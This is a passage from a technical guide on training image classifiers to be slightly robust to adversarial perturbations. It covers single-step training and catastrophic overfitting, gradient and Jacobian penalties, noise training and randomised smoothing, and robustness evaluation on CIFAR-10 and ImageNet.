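Their ImageNet run was also short, at 15 epochs instead of 90. They raised and lowered the learning rate on a schedule, used 16-bit arithmetic where possible and started with smaller images. These shortcuts may reduce clean accuracy, which a developer chooses a small budget to preserve. Their ResNet-50 at 2/255 reached 60.90% clean accuracy, against 69.10% for the one that Salman and colleagues trained at the same budget for 90 epochs, although the two runs also differed in other ways. Changing the image size is also a problem under the ℓ2 norm, because a fixed ε allows 2.2 times as much change per value in an image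 160 pixels wide as in one 352 pixels wide, the sizes in their first two phases. The developer would have to scale ε with the width.

### Released weights

Downloading already trained networks takes the least compute. Salman and colleagues released all their ImageNet weights and their code. They provide a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50, each at all ten ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. All of these except the widest are also available at the five ℓ∞ budgets. Six other architectures, among them DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2, are available only in a standard version and at an ℓ2 budget of 3, so none of them offers slight robustness.

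The weights have the permissive MIT licence. Springer and colleagues used them because training their own ImageNet networks would have cost too much, and they generated attacks only with ResNet-50 for the same reason. A developer who needs a newer architecture, another dataset or a perturbation budget between 1 and 3 still has to train their own network.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

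Single-step training sets K = 1 and uses FGSM to make the training images. It needs half the computation of the three-step recipe, 2 pairs of passes instead of 4. The danger is catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues first named. During training, the network suddenly loses its protection against PGD while getting better at resisting the single-step attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss was no longer close to linear, so the single step no longer pointed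 towards the worst perturbation.

The collapsed network has learned to classify points correctly where the single step lands, but its loss is high elsewhere in the ball. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested such a network at several attack budgets. It classified 91.33% of the images correctly under FGSM at 5/255, but only 38.17% at the smaller budget of 3/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at both budgets. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has adapted to perturbations of a particular size.

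Training does not correct the collapse, because the training loss stays low. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during a collapse, along with a running average of the weights. Between two saved copies, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse.

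A developer who watches only the training loss or clean accuracy will therefore miss the collapse. A weak test attack can also mislead. In the same experiment, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% as the network collapsed. The attack's steps of 2/255 add up to 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255. The test at the end of each epoch should use at least ten steps and enough total distance to cross the perturbation ball.

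### What causes the collapse

Starting FGSM from a random point often helps. At ℓ∞ 8/255, Wong and colleagues got 0.00% accuracy under PGD when they trained without a random start. With a random start, they got 46.06% using a step of 10/255 but 0.00% using a step of 16/255. They suggested that the random start helps because the network trains on more varied perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation. They ran ten-step PGD and then forced every value of the perturbation to +ε or −ε, which removes the intermediate sizes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD, so removing them did no harm. They argue instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, and that the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a random start gives perturbations the same average length as a plain FGSM step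 of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% they got with a random start. Both figures come from runs they stopped early.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) again attributes the problem to a lack of variety, this time in the directions of single-step attacks. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the experiment with ±ε removed variety in size but kept PGD's repeated search, and therefore much of its variety in direction. The dispute matters little in practice at a small budget, because the perturbation is short and one step already points in nearly the right direction.

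### Instability grows with the budget

Teymourian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ∞ budgets with four single-step methods, all designed to avoid the collapse. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the step. MultiGrad leaves out parts of the gradient. ATAS and SORA, the team's own method, adjust the step size during training. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD, with the variation between runs.

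| Method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.53 ± 0.17 | 41.91 ± 0.38 | 12.08 ± 9.60 | 8.86 ± 6.29 |
| MultiGrad | 66.49 ± 0.22 | 43.33 ± 0.25 | 36.65 ± 0.63 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 66.44 ± 0.20 | 48.73 ± 0.44 | 37.54 ± 0.63 | 29.23 ± 0.59 |
| SORA | 66.86 ± 0.30 | 48.64 ± 0.44 | 37.32 ± 0.42 | 27.12 ± 0.36 |

Part of the decline is normal, because a larger budget lets the attacker change the image more. The zero for MultiGrad at 16/255 and the large variation for ATAS from 12/255 are the signs of instability. At 4/255 every method works, and three of the four are within half a percentage point of one another.

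The smallest budget in the table is half the CIFAR-10 benchmark budget, so networks trained at 1/255 should be even less likely to collapse. The results of Andriushchenko and Flammarion support this. Plain FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at 6/255 or below, or on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255. Adding a random start prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. On ImageNet at 6/255, the version with the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the usual pattern. They could not repeat the ImageNet runs, so that result may be chance.

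The safe range also depends on the images, and a budget that is safe for ordinary photographs may not be safe for images with fine texture and similar-looking classes. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM reached 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while SORA reached 35.54%. They also show a network that collapsed when trained with a single step of 3/255 on TissueMNIST, another medical dataset.

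Single-step training is less well supported under the ℓ2 norm, which most of the ImageNet grid uses. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that both "free" training and the single-step method of Wong and colleagues assume an ℓ∞ budget. The near-linearity argument applies to either norm, but the safe ranges above come from ℓ∞ experiments. For an ℓ2 network, the three-step recipe is the better-tested choice.

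If a single-step run collapses, the simplest remedy is to add attack steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two steps can still fail at large perturbation budgets. They proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps gradients at nearby points aligned. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM, which loses most of the time saved by using a single step. Pan goes back to the averaged weights whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. This adds almost no computation, but it fails with plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

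### Mixing clean and adversarial images

The loop above trains only on perturbed images. A developer can also keep some clean ones and minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

λ · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − λ) · L(θ, x + δ, y)

With λ = 1 this is standard training, and with λ = 0 it is the loop above. Mixing also makes training milder, but its effect differs from that of a smaller budget. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 3, half of the objective still penalises the network for relying on patterns that a perturbation of size 3 can reverse, whereas with λ = 0 and ε = 0.1 the network can keep any pattern that survives a perturbation of size 0.1. Mixing also adds a forward and a backward pass to each update if every clean image appears alongside its perturbed version.

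Batch normalisation, a common network component, complicates training on a mix of clean and perturbed images. It rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the batch, and at test time it uses running averages from training. Clean and perturbed images can produce different means and variances, and then a shared average fits neither group well. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) proposed AdvProp, which gives each group its own batch normalisation and shares all the other weights. After training, the developer discards the batch normalisation for perturbed images. AdvProp is meant to improve clean accuracy, and it raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 percentage points. The finished network uses only the clean statistics, so its robustness needs a separate test.

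Keeping separate statistics for the two groups of images should matter less at a small budget, because the groups are almost identical. Still, Pan had to recompute the statistics for each saved set of weights before testing. Without that step, the difference between the averaged and the collapsed weights disappeared.

Later methods often use the clean image as a reference point. TRADES, which Teymourian and colleagues include in their comparison, penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and the perturbed image. Pan's method applies the label only to the clean image and pulls the two outputs together. When Pan measured the difference from the attack's random starting point instead of from the clean image, the network lost its robustness. Pan also tried to avoid the extra forward pass for the clean image, but every attempt failed. Using clean images did not prevent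 catastrophic overfitting either. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 collapsed until Pan added a step that returns the network to averaged weights.

### Common mistakes

With most small-budget errors, the program still runs normally and produces a plausible network. For example, if the pixels run from 0 to 255 and the developer sets ε = 0.1, the true budget is about 0.0004 on the 0-to-1 scale. Training then uses four times the compute to produce what is practically a standard network, and the high clean accuracy looks like a success. The reverse error is easier to notice because the network learns almost nothing. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ budget is 1 instead of 1/255, the loss on ImageNet stays near 6.9, the value for guessing among 1,000 classes.

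A step size α left over from another budget ε is just as easy to miss. Defining α as a multiple of ε in the code, as both recipes do, prevents this mistake.

Normalisation centres and rescales each colour channel, so perturbing the image afterwards shrinks the true budget. Clipping also fails, because normalised ImageNet values run from about −2.1 to 2.6, and clipping them to between 0 and 1 destroys much of the image. The usual solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack works on pixels from 0 to 1 and the gradient passes through the normalisation automatically.

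Under the ℓ2 norm, the program must also compute a separate length for each image. If it computes one length over a whole batch of 512, the images share the budget, and ε = 0.5 leaves each image about 0.022 on average.

Sixteen-bit arithmetic is also risky at the smallest budgets. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in the common half-precision format are about 0.0005 apart. An ℓ2 budget of 0.05, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each value by about 0.00013. If the program stores the perturbed image in this format, rounding removes the change from roughly three quarters of the values in that range and makes it almost four times as large in the rest. Wong and colleagues did not have this problem at ℓ∞ 2/255, where a full change is 16 times the gap. For smaller budgets, keeping the attack and the first layer in 32-bit arithmetic is safer.

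A check on one batch catches most of these errors. Just before the weight update, the developer converts x + δ back to the 0-to-1 scale, subtracts the original image and prints the size of the difference for each image. None of these sizes should exceed ε, and most should be close to it. The loss should also be higher on the perturbed images than on the originals, though perhaps only slightly at the smallest budgets.

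## Gradient penalties and noise as alternatives

A few attack steps are enough at a small perturbation budget because the loss is nearly linear close to the image. For the same reason, a developer can skip the attack and penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead.

### The small-budget limit

Let g again be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, also called the input gradient. For a small perturbation δ, a first-order expansion gives

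L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g · δ

where g · δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. One attack step of size ε, as in PGD, makes this sum as large as possible. The largest sum is ε‖g‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget and ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁, under an ℓ∞ budget. Both cases fit one formula:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖*

Here ‖g‖* is the dual norm, the largest value of g · δ over all perturbations δ of size 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

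Small-budget adversarial training acts much like standard training with a penalty on the input gradient, weighted by ε. Computing this penalty requires no attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the correspondence for training that counts the clean and the perturbed image equally, which halves the weight to ε/2. So, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images at budget ε is the same as training only on perturbed images at ε/2. The two methods differ more as the budget grows.

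They also tested the result on CIFAR-10 by training a small convolutional network many times with gradient penalties, single-step attacks and seven-step PGD at various strengths. When they plotted clean accuracy, average gradient size and vulnerability to attack against that strength, the curves for each penalty and the matching kind of adversarial training almost coincided. The test attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, about 1.3/255, so this is evidence only about small perturbations.

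### A worked example

As an example, a linear classifier with two inputs and weights (3, 4) sorts images into two classes. The margin m for an image is positive when the classifier's answer is correct, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). An image with a margin of 0.4 has a loss of 0.513.

The weights have an ℓ2 norm of 5, so an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by up to 5ε. The exact worst-case loss is therefore log(1 + e^(5ε − 0.4)). At a margin of 0.4, the loss rises at a rate of 0.401 per unit of margin lost, so the input gradient has norm 0.401 × 5 = 2.007. The first-order approximation of the worst-case loss is 0.513 + 2.007ε.

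| ℓ2 budget ε | Exact worst-case loss | First-order approximation | Share of the increase captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.621 | 0.613 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.744 | 0.714 | 87% |
| 1 | 4.61 | 2.52 | 49% |

The approximation is too low because the loss gets steeper as the margin falls. Its slope per unit of margin grows gradually from 0.401 towards 1, so its slope per unit of perturbation grows from about 2 towards 5. At ε = 0.2, the latter is about 3.2, and the approximation captures 77% of the increase in loss. A gradient penalty is therefore nearly the same as adversarial training at budgets well below 0.2, but not at budgets well above it.

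The classifier's answer flips at ε = 0.4/5 = 0.08, but the approximation is still fairly good at 0.1, so the equivalence extends past the point where the attack succeeds. The figure of 0.2 does not apply to deep networks, which have different gradients and are nonlinear in more complicated ways.

### Curvature

The next term in the expansion is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. In the linear example, it adds 3.00ε² to the approximate worst-case loss. With this term, the approximation matches the exact loss to three decimal places at ε = 0.05 and 0.1. At ε = 1 it overestimates the loss, giving 5.52 instead of 4.61, because the loss becomes nearly linear once the margin is clearly negative.

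Zhang and colleagues assume that each training image is a local minimum of the loss in pixel space, so g = 0 and the first-order term disappears. They derive a worst-case increase in loss of about ½κε², where κ is the largest eigenvalue of H, the strongest upward curvature in any direction. On this account, adversarial training penalises curvature in proportion to ε².

The assumption fails badly in the linear example. At ε = 0.05, curvature alone gives a worst-case loss of 0.521 instead of 0.621, so it accounts for only 7% of the true increase. Choosing an image the classifier is surer about does not help, because the gradient and the curvature shrink together. At any margin, the curvature term is at most 2.5ε times the gradient term, or 12.5% of it at ε = 0.05.

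Deep networks also have nonzero input gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient over 10,000 ImageNet validation images was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for the one that Salman and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 57 means that even an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5/255 can raise the loss by about 0.11 to first order.

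Those were validation images, but the assumption concerns training images, where Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much smaller gradients. The assumption may be roughly right for some of them. But the gradient term is proportional to ε and the curvature term to ε², so unless the gradient is exactly zero, the assumption becomes less accurate as ε shrinks. It is therefore least safe for slightly robust networks.

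The measurements by Zhang and colleagues do not depend on this derivation. They found that curvature falls steeply as the training budget rises from zero, which a gradient penalty could also explain. The same paper also approximates the curvature by the squared length of the gradient. In the linear example the two are 6.0 and 4.0, so the approximation is rough but of the right order of magnitude. The approximation also conflicts with the local-minimum assumption, because the gradient is zero at a local minimum and the curvature would then have to be zero too.

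### Penalising the input gradient

Input-gradient regularisation minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖g‖

where λ is the penalty weight. The norm should be the dual of the one that measures the attack. The usual implementation is double backpropagation. The first backward pass computes g, and a second one goes back through that computation to find how ‖g‖ changes with the weights. Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, long before anyone used it against attacks.

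A cheaper version avoids the second derivative. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, take a short step of length h along the gradient's direction d and estimate the squared slope as

((L(θ, x + hd, y) − L(θ, x, y)) / h)²

The point x + hd is the image that a single-step ℓ2 attack with budget h would produce. Single-step adversarial training uses the same kind of image but minimises the loss there, whereas this method penalises the squared rise in the loss. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 took about 33 hours to train with this method, compared with 20 hours for standard training.

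A CIFAR-10 experiment compared a squared ℓ1-norm gradient penalty with seven-step adversarial training at ℓ∞ 2/255, a quarter of the benchmark budget. The evaluation applied four attacks, some of which do not rely on local gradients, to 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.64% | 29.18% | 2.06 |
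| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 10.82 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 5.22 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 5.15 |

At nearly equal clean accuracy, robust accuracy was 8 percentage points lower with the penalty than with adversarial training. Increasing the penalty's weight closed most of that gap but reduced clean accuracy by nearly 3 points. Training with the penalty took half as long as seven-step adversarial training, but seven steps are more than necessary for a budget of 2/255. Single-step training would have taken roughly 3 to 4 hours, based on the number of passes.

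A small gradient is not enough for robustness. Halving the weights in the linear example, to (1.5, 2), halves the margin to 0.2 and cuts the gradient from 2.007 to 1.125, but the answer still flips at a distance of 0.08. Finlay and Oberman give a sufficient condition that takes this into account. It uses a loss that is negative when the answer is right and positive when it is wrong. If ω(ε) is the most by which this loss can exceed its linear approximation, no perturbation of size ε can change the answer as long as

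−loss ≥ ε‖g‖* + ω(ε)

The network therefore needs a large margin and low curvature as well as a small gradient. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so it was estimated by sampling, and the condition then gives only an estimate of robustness.

### Gradient-regularised ImageNet networks

For years, gradient penalties did worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues nearly closed the gap with Swin-B, a transformer. They started from pretrained weights, trained for 100 epochs with an ℓ1 penalty on clean images only, and tested the network with AutoAttack:

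| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step PGD, ε = 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the two methods shrinks from 4.5 percentage points at 4/255 to 0.4 at 1/255, as the first-order argument predicts. But the researchers point out that a network trained with PGD at 1/255 might have done better at that budget. Their penalty was also strong enough to compete at the benchmark budget. They did not train a slightly robust version, which would need a smaller penalty weight and should keep more of the standard network's clean accuracy.

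The penalty needed 5 forward or backward passes per batch, compared with 8 for three-step PGD and 2 for standard training. Measured times were roughly proportional to these counts, at 1.85, 2.94 and 0.75 seconds respectively. Single-step adversarial training needs only 4 passes and rarely collapses at small perturbation budgets, so the penalty does not save time when the goal is slight robustness.

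The gradient penalty's success also depended on the activation function. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 30.00% robust accuracy with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but only 6.82% with the ReLU. Clean accuracy with the ReLU also fell, to 16.94%. PGD training gave 32.64% robust accuracy with GELU and 31.60% with the ReLU. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. The penalty's derivative does not include these jumps, so following it may not reduce the penalty.

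This failure may not matter at a small weight. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used ReLU networks in their CIFAR-10 experiment, and the penalties closely matched adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman also used ReLUs, and their finite step h can cross a boundary between linear pieces, so their penalty can reflect the jump in the gradient there.

A gradient penalty is most attractive for a network with smooth activations and a very small budget. It has no attack step size to set, and it never stores a perturbed image, so 16-bit rounding cannot erase the perturbation. PGD training is safer for ReLU networks and for any budget large enough for curvature to matter. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight, and a very low initial learning rate to prevent training from failing.

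*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes a regulariser that needs less computation, with only one forward and one backward pass per update. It penalises changes in the network's prediction, using a linear description of the network around each image. This description covers only one linear piece of the network, whereas PGD can follow the loss across the boundaries between pieces. That limitation should matter less at a small budget, because a small perturbation crosses fewer boundaries.

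### Penalising the Jacobian

The input gradient measures how the loss responds to the pixels. The Jacobian J measures how the network's raw class scores, called logits, respond to them. It has one row for each class and one column for each pixel value. Jacobian regularisation minimises

L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2)‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

The two penalties differ most on images that the network classifies confidently. If the margin in the linear example is 4 instead of 0.4, the loss gradient falls from 2.007 to 0.090, so a gradient penalty is close to zero. The margin still changes by 5 per unit of perturbation, and a perturbation of size 1 raises the loss from 0.018 to 1.313, whereas the first-order formula gives 0.108. A Jacobian penalty is the same for both images, and it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

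Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate ‖J‖² from one pass. They draw a random unit vector v in logit space, compute the gradient of v · logits with respect to the pixels, and multiply its squared length by the number of classes. The average of this estimate over random directions is exactly ‖J‖². With batches of 100 images, one direction per image worked almost as well as the exact calculation. Training took 1.3 times as long as standard training for a small digit classifier and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

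An earlier paper, *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), also found that using a random projection does not reduce accuracy, and that penalising logits works somewhat better than penalising probabilities. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a different norm of the Jacobian and saves more time by updating the penalty only once every few iterations.

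On CIFAR-10, a Jacobian penalty with λ = 0.01 cut the average size of the Jacobian from 115.1 to 4.0 in a small convolutional network and lowered clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty can typically double the distance an attack needs without much loss of clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, their penalty beat adversarial training, but the comparison was uneven because the adversarial training used FGSM with budgets of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about 0.125. Their ImageNet results, from single runs with a ResNet-18, showed better resistance to attacks but no visible gain against random noise.

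Jacobian regularisation is a reasonable choice when a developer wants some robustness with less compute than three-step PGD and does not need to meet a particular perturbation budget. It can also supplement PGD training, as in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026). A smaller Jacobian is not always better, since the same paper shows that classifiers with a Jacobian of zero perform worse.

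### Training with Gaussian noise

Noise training replaces the worst perturbation with a random one. The developer adds noise to each pixel value, using an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and trains on the result. This takes almost the same amount of compute as standard training, and σ is the only new setting.

The first-order term averages to zero, because a random perturbation is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The second-order term remains:

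E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] ≈ L(θ, x, y) + (σ²/2) · trace(H)

The trace is the sum of H's diagonal entries. For a ReLU network, it equals a weighted squared size of the Jacobian, with weights that shrink as the network becomes more confident. For networks with smooth activations, it also includes a term for the curvature of the logits. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) finds the same two terms for noise added to a compressed representation of the image instead of the pixels.

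Noise training is therefore related to the gradient penalties, and Finlay and Oberman cite a 1995 proof by Bishop that it is equivalent to penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient. However, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that for nonlinear networks the equivalence requires infinitely many noise samples. The expansion above also requires the noise to be small.

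Random noise raises the loss much less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In the linear example, noise with a typical length of 0.05 raises the average loss by about 0.004, whereas the worst perturbation of that length raises it by 0.108. The difference grows with the number of pixels, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel while those of adversarial changes add up. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.05 has an ℓ2 length of about 19 but typically moves the image only about 0.05 along the gradient, which an attacker can do with a perturbation of length 0.05.

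Noise training makes sense when the expected problem is random, such as sensor noise, or when the developer lacks the compute for extra passes. PGD training is a better use of computation for protection against deliberate attacks, even small ones.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise at test time too. The network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the most common answer wins. Suppose the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

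σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, in the linear classifier with σ = 0.1, the margin of 0.4 varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The answer is right on 79% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.79) is about 0.8, and the guaranteed radius is 0.08, exactly the distance at which the answer flips.

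PGD training offers no such guarantee, so randomised smoothing is preferable when a user needs proof for each image. But according to Finlay and Oberman, a reliable estimate of p takes tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. The guarantee applies to the ℓ2 norm, and a network trained on noise but used without the vote has no guarantee.

The method is also poorly suited to preserving clean accuracy at small budgets, because the network has to cope with noise much larger than the perturbations it protects against. To guarantee a radius of 0.1 with σ = 0.05, the network must give the same answer on 97.7% of noisy copies. That noise is visible and changes a typical value by about 13 grey levels, while an attack of size 0.1, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, is invisible and changes it by less than a tenth of a level.

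### Penalty weights and budgets

A penalty weight can't be read directly as a perturbation radius, even though the first-order formula suggests λ = ε. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave the gradient term 1.5 times the weight that the formula gives for an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. That weight corresponds to a radius of 6/255 under the formula, but their network was less robust at 4/255 than the one trained with PGD at 4/255.

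Squaring the norm changes the meaning of the weight again, so that a single weight acts like a different radius on each image. Finlay and Oberman show that, if curvature is negligible, a squared penalty corresponds to an attacker who chooses a perturbation δ of any size to maximize the loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2λ). Under the ℓ2 norm, this attacker's best perturbation has length λ‖g‖₂. With λ = 0.1, the length is 0.2 for the linear example's image with a margin of 0.4 and 0.009 for the one with a margin of 4.

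Pixel scaling changes the weight just as it changes the budget. If the developer computes the gradient on pixels divided by a standard deviation of 0.225, the formula's weight becomes ε/0.225. Jacobian weights also depend on the scale of the logits. Hoffman and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and weights of 0.0001 to 0.001 on ImageNet.

In an experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them. Penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms also gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability once the researchers had rescaled the penalty weights, so a penalty chosen for one kind of attack helped against the other.

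Gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and PGD also change networks in a similar order as training gets stronger. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with each method, then measured their sensitivity to random changes that keep an image close to the set of natural images and to random changes that move it away. Under all three methods, mild training reduced sensitivity only to changes that move an image away from the set, and largely preserved accuracy. Stronger training eventually reduced sensitivity to the other changes as well, and accuracy fell steeply.

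A developer who wants a gradient penalty to match PGD training at a given budget therefore has to find the penalty weight by experiment. The most direct way is to train networks with several penalty weights, attack each with PGD at that budget, and compare their clean and robust accuracy with those of a network trained with PGD at the same budget.

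## Testing the result: accuracy lost and protection gained

A slightly robust network should classify clean images almost as well as a standard network and be much harder to fool with small perturbations. To check this, the developer needs clean accuracy and robust accuracy at several attack budgets, both for the new network and for a standard one with the same architecture and training settings. Many papers leave out the standard network, so readers can't tell how much clean accuracy was lost. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up the missing figures for the networks in RobustBench. In its ImageNet ranking, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy averaged 8.5 percentage points lower than that of standard networks with the same architecture.

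### The test procedure

1. Measure clean accuracy on the whole test set.
2. Pick attack budgets below, at and above the training budget, in the same norm. For an ImageNet network trained at ℓ2 0.5, suitable values are 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3.
3. Run AutoAttack at each budget, on the same images every time.
4. Run FGSM and a long PGD attack too, and look for signs that the gradients mislead the attacks.
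5. Do the same for the standard network.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. A single attack can overestimate robust accuracy because different attacks succeed on different images. For example, if one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on images 21 to 50, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the true figure is at most 50%.

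*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) used AutoAttack to re-test published defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 of 49 cases and more than 30 points in 8.

Running all four attacks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a fixed set of 5,000. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) does this with perturbation limits of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2. For large batches of experiments, it uses only one of the PGD variants, with 40 steps and three restarts, and estimates that this introduces an error of about 1 to 2 points. That is accurate enough to choose among training budgets, and the developer can run the full suite on the final choice.

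Some networks resist gradient attacks only because their gradients point in directions that don't help the attacker, and several simple checks can reveal this. PGD should fool at least as many images as FGSM at the same budget. Adding steps should change little once the attack is long enough. Square Attack should not fool many images that the gradient attacks missed. Robust accuracy should never rise with the attack budget, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. The collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues tested with FGSM failed this check, because its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. A tester who had used only the larger budget would have missed the problem. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy above chance at that budget means the attack is not working.

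Networks that do well against AutoAttack can still fail against other perturbations. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) slightly transformed an FGSM perturbation before adding it to the image, which fooled networks that had done well against AutoAttack and ordinary FGSM. They conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond the attacks their designers assumed.

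Such a failure can mean two things, depending on the size of the final perturbation. Moving a perturbation sideways by a few pixels hardly changes its norm. If the result is still within the budget, the score overstated the network's robustness, because robust accuracy is supposed to cover every perturbation of that size. If the result exceeds the budget, the score may be right, but the budget does not describe the threat. A developer who adds a shifted attack to the test should therefore record the norm of each perturbation after the shift and after clipping the pixels.

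### What robustness costs on ImageNet

The loss of accuracy is clearest in the networks that Salman and colleagues trained with the same recipe. The table shows their clean accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide.

| Training budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Twice as wide | Four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
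| ℓ2 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| ℓ2 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| ℓ2 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
| ℓ2 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| ℓ2 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
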